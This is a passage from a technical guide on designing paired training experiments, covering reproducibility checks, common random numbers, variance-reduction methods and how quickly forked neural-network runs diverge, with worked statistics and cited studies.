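Differences between programs can be larger than differences between machines. Tran and Dang also compared their own training program with the PyTorch one on the same machine, and its loss was lower at all eight evaluations, by 0.0608 on average. Something other than the amount of data, such as different initial weights or different arithmetic, must explain most of this gap, although they suggest that it arose mostly because their program used 0.195% more data per step. By step 2,000, the extra data amounted to only about four steps of training, which would lower the loss by about 0.001 at the rate it was then falling, while the actual gap was 0.041.

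The simplest remedy is to run both arms of each pair on the same machine with the same software. If they run one after the other, the experimenter should randomize which goes first. If they have to run at the same time on two different machines, the experimenter can assign the treated arm to one machine at random and swap the machines for the next pair. If machine B gives scores 0.5 points higher than machine A would, a pair with the treated arm on A gives the effect minus 0.5, and a pair with it on B gives the effect plus 0.5. The average of the two is the effect, provided the machine influences both arms equally.

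Tran and Dang's tests of training speed show why this matters. Measurements from different machines on different days had suggested that one version of their program was 0.8% slower than the other. When they ran both versions on one GPU in a single session, rotating the order because GPUs slow down as they warm up, that version was 2.9% faster.

If a run crashes, the scheduler may restart that arm on a different kind of GPU, which can undo random assignment. Each run's log should therefore record the machine, the type and number of GPUs, and the software versions, including any changes during the run.

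### The identical-arm test

An identical-arm test is a fork in which both arms receive the same treatment, usually none. It shows how much the arms differ when the treatment can't be the reason.

Before the test, the experimenter turns on deterministic settings and turns off autotuning. Truong set PyTorch to stop with an error if an operation had no deterministic version, instead of printing a warning and continuing. Exact repeats may also require giving up some speed in communication between GPUs. For example, NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils* turns off a feature that overlaps this communication with computation.

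These settings don't guarantee exact repeats. AMD found that its two deterministic switches did not control some of the kernels written specially for DeepSeek-V4. In tests with a small version of the model, two groups of these kernels still gave different results between runs in the backward pass. The configuration that repeated exactly used so much memory for attention that it worked only for short sequences.

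The test itself has five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint and compute a hash of it, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any bit changes.
2. Run the control arm for the full horizon, recording hashes of the weights and optimizer state along the way.
3. Hash the loaded checkpoint again. If its hash has changed, the arm shares memory with the checkpoint.
4. Run the control arm again from the same checkpoint and compare the hashes.
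5. Evaluate both models on the same inputs and compare hashes of their logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities.

Accuracy is too coarse for these comparisons, and even different losses can look identical if they are logged to only four decimal places. The logits are worth checking separately because two models with identical weights can still give different outputs if the evaluation is nondeterministic.

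The test should be as long as the planned fork, since a rare timing problem may not appear in the first 50 steps. It should also cover every kind of machine in the experiment and more than one stage of training. Truong tested early, middle and late checkpoints. If the treated arm runs extra code, one of the identical arms should run that code with the treatment set to have no effect. In Truong's experiment, that arm would multiply the weight decay by one instead of three. A difference caused by the extra code would then appear in the test, before the experimenter could mistake it for a treatment effect.

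If the hashes disagree, the next task is to find the first step at which they do. Comparing them every 100 steps narrows the search to a short stretch, which the experimenter can rerun twice while hashing every step. Within that step, the first quantity to differ points to the source:

| First quantity to differ | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Weights or optimizer state before the first update | Loading of the checkpoint, or shared memory |
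| IDs of the examples in the batch | Data loader |
| Loss on the same batch | Forward pass, including dropout |
| Gradients on a single GPU | Backward pass, especially atomic additions |
| Gradients after the GPUs combine them | Communication between GPUs |
| Weights after the update | Optimizer |
| Logits from identical weights | Evaluation |

Hashing everything at every step can be slow. It took Donaghy and colleagues about six seconds per step and cut training speed on their full cluster by 22%, largely because they copied the data off the GPUs first.

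*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) automates the search by fingerprinting the results of individual operations in two runs and reporting the first mismatch. At ByteDance, it diagnosed more than twenty problems in production training, including timing errors in kernels and hardware faults that had silently corrupted data. Exact repeats also make such problems easier to detect, because once the ordinary sources of nondeterminism are controlled, any remaining mismatch probably means that something is broken.

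### When the arms never match exactly

When exact repeats are too slow, or the experimenter can't change the training software, repeated identical-arm tests can show how large a gap to expect without any treatment. The measured gaps make up the null spread. The tests should use the same checkpoint, horizon and hardware as the real fork, since small differences can grow as training continues.

Suppose a treated arm scores 1.2 points higher than its control, and five identical-arm tests give gaps of 0.5, −0.8, 0.2, −0.4 and 0.9 points. The average gap between identical arms should be zero, so the experimenter can estimate the standard deviation directly from the squares:

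√((0.5² + 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.9²) / 5) = √0.38 ≈ 0.62

The treated gap is about 1.95 times this. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed and the treatment has no effect, a t-test with five degrees of freedom gives a probability of about 11% for a gap at least as large as the treated gap in either direction. The gap would have to reach about 1.6 points for that probability to fall to 5%.

A simpler comparison that doesn't assume a normal distribution gives a similar result. The treated gap is larger in absolute value than all five identical-arm gaps. If the treatment had no effect, each of the six independent gaps would be equally likely to be the largest, so this would happen one time in six. The result is suggestive, but reporting only that the treated gap exceeded every identical-arm gap would make it sound much stronger than it is.

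Five separate tests require ten runs, but six runs of the control give an equally precise estimate. The experimenter calculates the standard deviation of their scores and multiplies it by √2, because the gap between two runs' scores includes the noise of both. This assumes the treated arm is about as noisy as the control, which a few repeats of the treated arm can check.

The null spread can exceed a plausible effect. When Nadkarni and colleagues retrained models three times on identical data, the standard deviation of accuracy on the targeted questions ranged from 0 to 5.4 points across models and question sets. In most of those cases, a 1.2-point gap between a single pair of runs would be weak evidence of an effect.

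If the arms repeat exactly, every gap between identical arms is zero, and the treatment caused the 1.2-point gap in that pair. To see whether a trivial change would have produced a similar gap, the experimenter can run several sham arms, each with a different tiny change, such as flipping the last bit of one weight at the branch point. The spread of their gaps from the control replaces the null spread.

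## Pairing the arms with common random numbers

An identical-arm test measures the noise in a fork, and common random numbers can often reduce that noise without extra runs. The experimenter gives both arms of a pair the same data order, dropout masks and other random draws, then uses new draws for the next pair. If an unlucky sequence of batches lowers both arms' scores by two points, the difference between them stays the same.

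### The variance of a paired difference

Let Y₁ and Y₀ be the outcomes of the treated and control arms, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ over the random draws. Write e₁ and e₀ for how far each outcome falls from its own mean. The difference between the arms then falls e₁ − e₀ from its mean, and

(e₁ − e₀)² = e₁² + e₀² − 2e₁e₀

Averaged over the draws, the first two terms on the right are σ₁² and σ₀². The average of e₁e₀ is the covariance, which equals ρσ₁σ₀, where ρ is the correlation between the arms. Therefore

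Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

With independent draws from one checkpoint, ρ is zero. If shared draws make the arms rise and fall together, ρ is positive and the variance is smaller. *FlowCred* (2026), a method for training video generators, relies on this formula when it compares candidate prompts using the same seeds.

Averaging n independent pairs divides the variance by n. If both arms have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average difference is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n). Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, expresses the gain as an effective number of runs: when the variances are equal, r paired runs are as precise as r/(1 − ρ) unpaired ones. For five pairs with a standard deviation of 2 points in each arm:

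| Correlation between arms | Standard error of the difference | Unpaired runs needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 1.26 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 100 |
| −0.3 | 1.44 | 8 |

Pairing helps less if the treatment makes training noisier. With a standard deviation of 6 points in the treated arm and 2 in the control, and a correlation of 0.9, ten paired runs are about as precise as 22 unpaired ones, because most of the treated arm's noise has no counterpart in the control.

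Pairing affects only the precision of the estimated difference. The expected difference is the treated mean minus the control mean, whatever the correlation between the arms, so pairing can't correct bias from, for example, running every treated arm on newer GPUs.

Pairing may not narrow a confidence interval if the correlation between the arms is only weakly positive. With five pairs, a paired analysis estimates the noise from five differences, while an unpaired analysis uses all ten outcomes. A 95% interval therefore extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate with pairing and 2.31 without, so pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation is above roughly 0.3.

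When the pairs start from different checkpoints, some of the correlation between the arms comes from the checkpoints. Suppose each arm's variance is 4, of which 3 comes from differences between checkpoints and 1 from continuation noise, and the treatment has the same effect everywhere. The arms then have a correlation of 0.75 even if they use different seeds. Sharing the draws can remove only the continuation noise.

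### When shared draws help

Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, identified a class of simulations in which shared draws are certain to help. Their results rest on monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means the outcomes of both systems move in the same direction when a random input increases, and continuity means similar inputs give similar outcomes.

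A queue with one server has both properties. Each customer's departure time is

departure = service time + the later of (own arrival, previous customer's departure)

Making a service longer never makes departures earlier, and making it slightly longer delays them only slightly, if at all. If two queues with servers of different speeds use the same random draws, a run of slow services delays customers in both, so departure times in the two queues are positively correlated.

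Continuity matters most when the treatment is small. The noise in the difference stays about the same with independent draws however small the treatment is, but with shared draws it shrinks towards zero as the two systems become more alike. In Glasserman and Yao's class of systems, the standard deviation of the difference shrinks at least in proportion to the size of the treatment. Halving a small treatment might halve its effect, but the noise would fall at a similar rate.

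They advise looking at what happens when events change order. Suppose two types of customer share a server, and an experimenter compares two versions of the queue with different arrival times. Faster arrivals of one type delay the other type's departures. A draw that speeds up departures in one system could then slow down the departures being compared in the other, and sharing it might increase the variance. If the two versions differ only in service times, the order of arrivals can't change and the guarantee holds. The experimenter only needs to consider reorderings that the treatment could cause.

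Replacing documents in place keeps the training batches in the same order, but the treatment can still change when events such as loss spikes occur. For example, a difficult sequence of batches might trigger a spike at step 11,900 in the control arm, just before the measurement at step 12,000. A treatment that makes the model less stable might bring the spike forward to step 11,500, giving the model time to recover. With the same draws, the control arm would then have an unusually bad score and the treated arm an ordinary one. Gradient clipping and early stopping can have similar effects, because a small difference between the arms can determine whether they are triggered.

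Neural network training has no general guarantee of monotonicity. In the experiments of Yang and Park, a data order that worked well with one initialization was no better than average with others. The arms of a fork start from the same weights, so they are much more alike at first than runs with different initializations, but their correlation may still fall as the horizon grows.

Even a fairly ordinary simulation can produce a negative correlation. Wright and Ramsay (1979) report in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* that shared draws increased the variance when they compared policies in a typical inventory model. This could happen, for example, if a burst of demand triggers a reorder under one policy, leaving its shelves full, while stock under the other policy runs low without triggering an order.

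The experimenter should therefore measure the correlation in pilot runs, although a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If five pairs show a correlation of 0.5, a standard 95% interval for the true value runs from about −0.7 to 0.96.

### Sharing a seed is not enough

Using the same seed number in both arms doesn't ensure that they share much randomness. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained networks with and without memory of earlier observations to find a ball on small maps, using the same 30 seeds for both. Their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 percentage points across seeds, and the 95% interval for the average gap between them was 8.7 points wide. Independent seeds would have given an interval about 8.6 points wide, so the correlation between the two arms' success rates must have been close to zero. Both kinds of network saw the training maps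 in the same order, but their initial weights could not fully match because their structures differed.

Sharing only some of the randomness may also achieve little. Using the standard deviations from *Pre-training under infinite compute* (0.0076 when only initialization varied, 0.0082 when data order varied too), two runs with the same treatment that shared a data order but not an initialization would have a correlation of about

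1 − (0.0076/0.0082)² = 0.14

Sharing the initialization but not the data order would give a correlation of about 0.23 between paired runs. Ten paired runs would then give only as much precision as 12 or 13 unpaired ones. These figures are rough, but they suggest that an experimenter should share every source of randomness that the program controls.

A small effect can change sign between pairs even when the arms share both sources of randomness. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares language models with and without an initial phase of training on synthetic data, using three seeds. The synthetic data produced large gains on two language benchmarks at every seed. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the paired difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.

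### Keeping the draws synchronized

Draws are synchronized when each random number serves the same purpose in both arms. If a program takes its random numbers from one long sequence, an extra draw in one arm breaks the synchronization by shifting every later draw in that arm, just as dropping an image changed the crops of all the images after it.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated epidemic. Without a vaccine, the first random number results in person 1 being infected, the second sets that person's incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 becomes infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program doesn't need an incubation time, so it uses the second number for person 2. Vaccinating person 1 can then change whether person 2 becomes infected, even though the model contains no connection between them.

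The same thing can happen in a fork. Suppose the treated arm uses one random number to choose a replacement sentence, and the program draws its dropout masks from the same generator:

| Place in the random sequence | Use in the control arm | Use in the treated arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropout at step 10,001 | Choice of sentence |
| 2 | Dropout at step 10,002 | Dropout at step 10,001 |
| 3 | Dropout at step 10,003 | Dropout at step 10,002 |

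For simplicity, the table counts each mask as one draw. The arms have the same seed, but none of their dropout masks match. The average effect is still correct because each arm's masks are random in the usual way, but the experimenter loses the benefit of pairing. Buffalo and colleagues warn that misaligned draws can even make the correlation between the arms negative.

Using a separate generator for each purpose, such as dropout, data order and augmentation, partly solves this. An extra draw for augmentation then leaves dropout unchanged, but it still shifts all the later augmentations. Wright and Ramsay found that separate streams usually, but not always, reduced the variance most. Glasserman and Yao show that matching each draw to its counterpart reduces the variance more than any other assignment once the two systems are similar enough. A fork with a small treatment fits that condition.

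A more thorough solution, which Buffalo and colleagues recommend, is to tie every draw to an event, much as a program can compute each image's crop from its ID. A counter-based generator calculates each number from the seed and a key that identifies the event:

u = g(seed, key)

If an event never happens, the program never requests its random number, and no other number changes. In speed tests that Buffalo and colleagues cite, one such generator takes about twice as long as a common conventional one, while another is slightly faster.

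For training, the key can combine the purpose of the draw, the step and the example:

| Draw | Key |
|---|---|
| Dropout | "dropout", step, row in the batch, layer, unit |
| Random cropping of an image | "crop", image ID, number of passes through the data |
| Sampled answer in the final test | "test", question ID, answer number, token position |

The key must distinguish separate events. If the dropout key leaves out the row, every example in a batch gets the same mask. If the cropping key leaves out the number of passes, each image gets the same crop on every pass. The key must also exclude anything the treatment can change. Including the current loss, for example, would give the arms different masks as soon as their losses differed.

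Deciding which events count as the same is part of the experimental design. Suppose the treated arm replaces a document. If the dropout key uses the row, the replacement gets the same mask as the original. If the key uses an ID calculated from the text, the replacement gets a new mask, and the difference between the arms includes extra dropout noise. For in-place replacement, the row is usually the better choice because it keeps everything except the text the same. Buffalo and colleagues discuss a similar choice in a simulated clinic, where the random number for an infection could belong either to a patient's appointment or to a particular patient-worker pair.

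An identical-arm test can also check synchronization if one arm makes the treatment's extra random draws but ignores them. A perfect match is reassuring but not conclusive, because the real treatment might trigger code paths that the test doesn't.

### An experiment with 22 shared seeds

Sharma measured the benefit of pairing in TaxAI, a simulated economy in which a government and 100 households learn through reinforcement learning. Sharma trained the simulation on the same 22 seeds with and without the treatment, which let the government pay every household a basic income. The experiment covered three government objectives: raising economic output (GDP), reducing inequality, or both. Across these objectives, the correlation between arms ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 for GDP and from 0.68 to 0.96 for wealth inequality.

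The table gives the estimated effects when the government pursued both goals. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, with 0 meaning perfect equality.

| Outcome | Effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Taxes as a share of GDP | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |
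| GDP per person (hundred thousands) | −0.9 | −3.1 to 1.3 | −23.1 to 21.2 |

The first three intervals exclude zero only with pairing, and the one for income inequality barely does. For wealth inequality, an unpaired experiment would have needed about 900 runs instead of 44 to match the precision. When the government pursued only GDP, all four intervals include zero even with pairing.

The estimated effects are the same in both analyses because Sharma calculated both sets of intervals from the same runs. The unpaired intervals don't account for the shared seeds. An experimenter who shares every draw but then compares the arms with an ordinary two-sample test would lose the benefit in the same way.

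Sharma suggests that the correlations were high because training settles into one of a few kinds of tax policy, and the seed largely determines which. Adding the basic income then changes the details of that policy. In support of this, the typical difference in GDP between arms with the same seed was less than 15% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, it was 50% to 70%.

These results come from one simulator and one type of treatment, and Sharma says that the benefit elsewhere is an open question. Sharing seeds may also help less in a fork. Sharma's seeds controlled the initial conditions as well as the later randomness, but the arms of a fork already share everything before the branch point. If the checkpoint has settled into one kind of solution, the variation that pairing removed in TaxAI may be absent from both arms.

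### Blocking

Running both arms of a pair on the same machine is an example of blocking, which means grouping runs with the same conditions and comparing the arms within each group. A pair that shares a seed is also a block of two.

Let σ_b² be the variance between blocks and σ² the remaining variance in each run. With n independent runs per arm, the variance of the estimated effect is

- 2(σ_b² + σ²)/n if the runs land on machines at random
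- 2σ²/n if every block contains one run from each arm

With four runs per arm and both standard deviations equal to 1 point, blocking reduces the standard error from 1.0 to 0.71.

*Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training objectives from the same base checkpoint, with three seeds for each, so its runs can be paired by seed. One seed ran on four GPUs in both arms, and the other two seeds ran on two. If the number of GPUs affects both arms equally, it can't change the difference between their means, but it does inflate the standard deviation that the paper reports for each arm. Subtracting one arm's results from the other's within each seed would remove that inflation. In this case, the difference between the objectives was large enough that the choice between paired and unpaired analysis didn't matter, since the worst run with the new objective beat the best run with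 the old one on each reported metric.

Blocking can fail if the conditions affect the arms differently. For example, if the treatment uses low-precision arithmetic that one type of GPU handles badly, the treatment effect will vary between blocks, and subtracting one arm from the other won't remove that variation.

When a fork has more than two arms, such as a treated arm, a control and a sham, sharing the same draws may produce a different correlation for each pair of arms. A standard blocked analysis assumes the correlation is the same for every pair. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* instead uses a regression that allows any pattern of correlations. *Control-variate models of common random numbers for multiple comparisons with the best* (1993) offers another approach for comparing several systems at once.

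### Control variates

A control variate is a measurement X that predicts some of the noise in the result and has a known average, μ_X. The experimenter uses it to adjust each paired difference D:

D_adjusted = D − b(X − μ_X), where b = Cov(D, X)/Var(X)

This choice of b gives the smallest variance, (1 − R²)Var(D), where R is the correlation between D and X. The adjustment does not change the expected difference if b is fixed in advance.

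The loss before the branch point is a useful control variate when the pairs start from different checkpoints. Suppose a run has 100 saved checkpoints and the experimenter forks five chosen at random. Measuring the loss of all 100 takes little compute, so the experimenter can calculate their average exactly. If the average loss of the five is 0.1 higher, and the effect of the edit is typically 0.3 more negative for each extra unit of loss, the adjustment changes an average difference between the arms of −0.14 to −0.14 − (−0.3 × 0.1) = −0.11. When every pair starts from the same checkpoint, this adjustment does nothing, because the loss before the branch point is the same for all of them.

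In that case, the experimenter can use the control arm's loss over its first 100 steps after the branch point. This loss varies with the random draws, and the treatment can't affect it. The experimenter can estimate its average with extra short runs of the control. *Efficiency Improvement Techniques* (Glynn, 1994) describes a way to weigh such reductions in variance against the extra computing time.

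Suppose the main experiment has five pairs with a horizon of 2,000 steps, for a total of 20,000 steps. Fifty short control runs add 5,000 steps, or 25%. If b is known, they reduce the variance of the average difference by 32% when R is 0.6, but by only 8% when R is 0.3. Spending the same computing time on more pairs would reduce the variance by 20%.

R can be low in a paired experiment because X needs to predict the difference between the arms. The control arm's early loss may predict its final score very well, but if it predicts the treated arm's score equally well, pairing has already removed that noise.

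Estimating b can also offset the reduction in variance. If the data are normally distributed and the experimenter estimates b from the same n pairs, the variance increases by a factor of (n − 2)/(n − 3). With five pairs, this factor is 1.5, so a 36% reduction shrinks to 4%. Pilot runs can provide a separate estimate of b. The treated arm's early loss is not a suitable control variate because the treatment may have changed it.

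### Antithetic variates

Antithetic variates reduce noise by balancing each run against another with opposite draws. Where the original run uses a random number u between 0 and 1, its partner uses 1 − u. If two pairs have opposite draws and give differences D and D′, the variance of their average is

Var((D + D′)/2) = Var(D)(1 + q)/2

where q is the correlation between D and D′. Two independent pairs have a q of zero, so opposite draws help only if q is negative.

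An experimenter could apply this idea to data order by running a second pair with the batches reversed. The reverse of a random order is also random, so the average of the two differences still estimates the effect over all orders. In the river example, one order might put most of the river documents just before the measurement and give a difference of −0.14. The reversed order would put them near the start and might give −0.08. The average, −0.11, depends less on where the documents fell.

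Glasserman and Yao point out that antithetic variates also depend on some form of monotonicity. Reversing the order may not help if documents have their greatest effect in the middle of the stretch. The method fails completely when opposite draws have the same effect. For example, an experimenter might add a small random change to the weights at the branch point in one pair and its opposite in another. If the model is near a minimum of the loss, both changes raise the loss by about the same amount, so the second pair adds almost no information.

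Combining opposite draws with shared draws can backfire, as *Antithetic Variates, Common Random Numbers and Optimal Computer Time Allocation in Simulation* warns. Take two pairs with opposite draws, and suppose every run has variance σ². Let a be the correlation between the two runs of the same arm, and b the correlation between the treated run of one pair and the control run of the other. The variance of the average difference is

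σ²(1 − ρ + a − b)

Opposite draws are meant to give a negative value of a, which reduces the variance. But if the arms respond similarly to the draws, b will also be negative, which increases the variance. With ρ = 0.9, a = −0.40 and b = −0.45, the variance is 0.15σ², compared with 0.10σ² for two ordinary pairs that share draws only within each pair. Using opposite draws without sharing any between the arms would give 0.60σ².

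The same paper finds that none of the three options is always best, and proposes choosing among them with pilot runs. *Strategies for Combining Antithetic Variates and Control Variates in Designed Simulation Experiments* finds that the benefit of combining these two methods depends on how well the control variates predict the outcome. If a pilot already shows a high correlation between arms that share draws, the experimenter has little to gain from adding opposite draws.

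## How long pairing helps, and where to branch

Pairing reduces noise only while the two arms respond to the same draws in the same way. At the branch point they have identical weights, so a difficult batch affects both alike. Once the treatment has made their weights differ, the same batch can help one arm and hurt the other. If the arms drift far enough apart, sharing draws may stop reducing noise. How soon this happens depends on the stage of training, so the experimenter should choose the branch point and the horizon together.

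### How fast the gap can grow

Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, derived a limit on how quickly two runs of stochastic gradient descent can separate when they start from the same weights and use the same random draws, but train on datasets that differ in one example. They wanted to explain why briefly trained models do well on new data, but a fork whose treatment replaces one example has the same setup.

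Let w and w′ be the weights of the two arms, and δ the distance between them. In a step where both arms train on the same example, each subtracts the learning rate α times the gradient of the same loss f. The difference between their weights becomes

(w − w′) − α(∇f(w) − ∇f(w′))

Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β times the distance between two points, so a large β means a sharply curved loss. The second term is then at most αβδ long, which gives

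δ_new ≤ (1 + αβ)δ

In the step where the examples differ, the two gradients come from different losses. If no gradient is longer than L, each arm moves by at most αL, so

δ_new ≤ δ + 2αL

With batches of B examples, only one of which differs, the gap that first opens is at most 2αL/B.

A stronger result holds if the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Write d for the difference in weights and g for the difference in gradients. After a shared step, the squared distance is

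|d − αg|² = δ² − 2α d·g + α²|g|²

For a convex loss, d·g is at least |g|²/β, so the right-hand side is at most δ² − α(2/β − α)|g|². If α is no larger than 2/β, this is at most δ², so the gap never grows on shared steps.

Whether the gap between the arms shrinks depends on the shape of the loss. For a single weight w with loss ½hw², a shared step with learning rate α multiplies the gap by |1 − αh|. If h is positive, the loss is a bowl and the gap shrinks, unless the step overshoots the bottom by enough to widen it. If h is negative, the loss is a hilltop and the gap grows. A neural network's loss has regions of both kinds, so only the weaker limit applies.

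Take a learning rate of 0.001, β = 10, L = 1 and one example per batch. If the arms differ only in their first example, that step opens a gap of at most 0.002. The table shows how large the gap could be after further steps on shared examples:

| Shared steps | Convex loss | Other losses, from the growth factor of 1.01 | Any loss, from the size of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
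| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 42 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 880,000 | 4.0 |

Neither arm can move more than 0.001 per step, which gives the limit in the last column. After about 650 steps, this limit is tighter than the one from the growth factor. All of these figures are upper bounds. The gap would grow by 1% at every step only if it always pointed in the direction where the loss curves downwards most sharply, and a real gap may grow much more slowly or shrink.

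Hardt and colleagues tested this by training three image classifiers and a small language model on pairs of datasets that differed in one example. The distance between the two models' weights in each pair grew more slowly than the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and the team called its bounds "pessimistic".

Their analysis also suggests that the later a change is made, the less it can grow. If the learning rate falls as c/t, where t is the step, a gap that opens at step t₀ can grow by step T by a factor of at most about (T/t₀)^(βc). With βc = 1, a gap from step 100 could grow 100-fold by step 10,000, while one from step 5,000 could only double. In their ImageNet experiment, the weights diverged considerably less when the replaced example came at the end of each pass through the data than at the beginning.

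The analysis covers plain gradient descent. With Adam, a difference in weights also changes the running averages of the gradients, which affect later updates, so the growth factor doesn't apply directly.

### When image classifiers become stable

The distance between two models' weights isn't enough on its own to tell whether they behave differently, so researchers often measure the loss barrier. This is the largest amount by which the loss, measured along the straight line between the two sets of weights, exceeds a linear interpolation of the two models' losses. If there is almost no barrier, the models lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

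Frankle and colleagues used this idea, with classification error in place of loss, to find out when training noise stops determining the basin. They branched image classifiers at many points and gave the two copies different data orders and augmentations. When they branched at initialization, networks on the line between the finished copies did no better than guessing, except for the smallest architecture. The barrier fell below two percentage points once they branched late enough:

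| Network | Dataset | Share of training before the branch point |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small images) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that branch later also have less time to separate, which could have explained the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule in the two CIFAR-10 networks and trained every copy for the full length of a normal run. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

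Fort and colleagues also found that the barrier fell close to zero when the copies separated after two to five passes through the data. Copies in the same basin still disagreed about some test images, though less so the later they had separated. A negligible barrier therefore doesn't make two models interchangeable, especially if the experiment measures a handful of specific answers.

The copies in both experiments had different noise after the branch point, so neither shows how long paired arms stay similar. Kwok and colleagues addressed this with their spawn-and-perturb experiments, in which both copies had the same randomness and differed only by a slight disturbance to one copy's weights.

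For ResNet-20, changing a single weight at initialization by well below the size of ordinary hardware noise was enough to produce a barrier. When Kwok and colleagues applied small disturbances 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only disturbances about a tenth the size of the initial weights still produced barriers. Branching these classifiers little more than 100 steps into training, rather than at initialization, would have made a fork far more stable.

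Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially during training, although a linear approximation of training allows the distance to do so. The curves for large and small disturbances were nearly identical. In the simulations that Glasserman and Yao studied, making two systems more alike reduces the noise in their difference. Early in training, a smaller treatment may not reduce the noise, because even the smallest one leads to about the same separation as a large one.

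Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start and using a wider, shallower network both made training more stable, but even together they did not remove the barriers that arose from disturbances at initialization. Adam was less stable than plain gradient descent. The paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about whether larger batches and weight decay help, so an experimenter shouldn't rely on either.

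Branching later doesn't always help with language models. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the final checkpoint gave the largest barriers. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on math problems was also less stable when it started from later checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may overfit a model to its pretraining data and make it brittle. The disturbances in these experiments came during fine-tuning, so the results apply most directly to forks that change the training task at or after the branch point.

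### Sensitive stretches of pretraining

Stability can vary a great deal between nearby checkpoints during pretraining. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* describes paired continuations from checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter language model trained for 5,000 steps. In each pair, one copy received a weight disturbance of nominal size 0.00001, and both copies then trained on the same batches.

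| | Branch at step 2,000 | Branch at step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the copies' updates after 200 steps, relative to the size of one update | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Positions where the copies disagreed about the most likely next token after 1,000 steps | About 27% | 1% to 1.5% |

Two unrelated updates of equal size would differ by about 1.41 on the scale in the first row. So after 200 steps the copies from step 2,000 were still moving together, but only partly, even though the disturbance was tiny.

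Their average losses differed by at most 0.06 nats even when more than a quarter of their top predictions differed. When a model is almost undecided between two tokens, a tiny change can reverse its choice with little effect on the loss. The experimenter should therefore measure how long pairing helps using the outcome that the claim is about. For example, two arms might have similar losses long after shared draws have stopped cancelling noise in their answers about one river.

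The most sensitive part of training also varied between runs. The paper's sensitivity score peaked at step 2,000 with one seed, 1,500 with another and 3,500 with a third. The stable checkpoints all fell between steps 4,000 and 5,000. A pilot on one run may therefore not identify a stable branch point in another. In a run with a 20% lower learning rate, the contrast was smaller but still large: the difference between updates was 0.78 at sensitive checkpoints and 0.16 at stable ones.

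Shared draws can still help after the copies separate. Losses on held-out text differed by about 0.5 nats when the copies received different batch orders, but by less than 0.06 when they shared the batches and differed only in the initial disturbance. Copies also don't always keep separating. In a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, disturbed and undisturbed copies disagreed on an average of 2.3% of top predictions after both 200 and 1,000 steps.

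### One changed row in GPT-2

Speck and Shepard followed the effect of one changed row to the end of pretraining. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, using eight seeds in each of four conditions. The control kept the original row. In the other three conditions, they swapped that row at step 200 for one containing a 194-token passage. The passage was either about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964, about an invented Beatles pianist, or made up of random characters.

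The four models with each seed were identical until step 200, so the experiment is equivalent to eight forks with four arms each. The models branched about 2% of the way through training, just as the learning rate peaked.

The table shows the average absolute difference in training loss between each treated arm and its control, in nats:

| Step | Invented pianist | Real drummer | Random characters |
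|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |
| 210 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| 250 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 9,535 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Speck and Shepard don't explain the early dip. Part of it occurred because the arms had the same weights when the program computed the loss at step 200, so the difference at that step reflects only the text in the batch. From the next step on, the batches were identical, so any difference in loss came from the weights. An experimenter who measured the gap at step 210 would have underestimated its peak by a factor of 100 or more.

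The weights kept separating long after the loss gap had started to close. For the invented pianist, the distance from the control grew about 4% per step, from 1.4 at step 249 to 8.7 at step 299. At that rate it would have reached its final value of 237 in about 90 more steps, but it was still only 220 at step 5,049. Rapid growth just after a branch point is therefore a poor predictor of the separation thousands of steps later.

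At the end of training, Speck and Shepard compared the effect of the changed row with the effect of changing the seed:

| | Treated arm and its control | Controls with different seeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Loss barrier | 0.148 | 4.93 | 3.0% |

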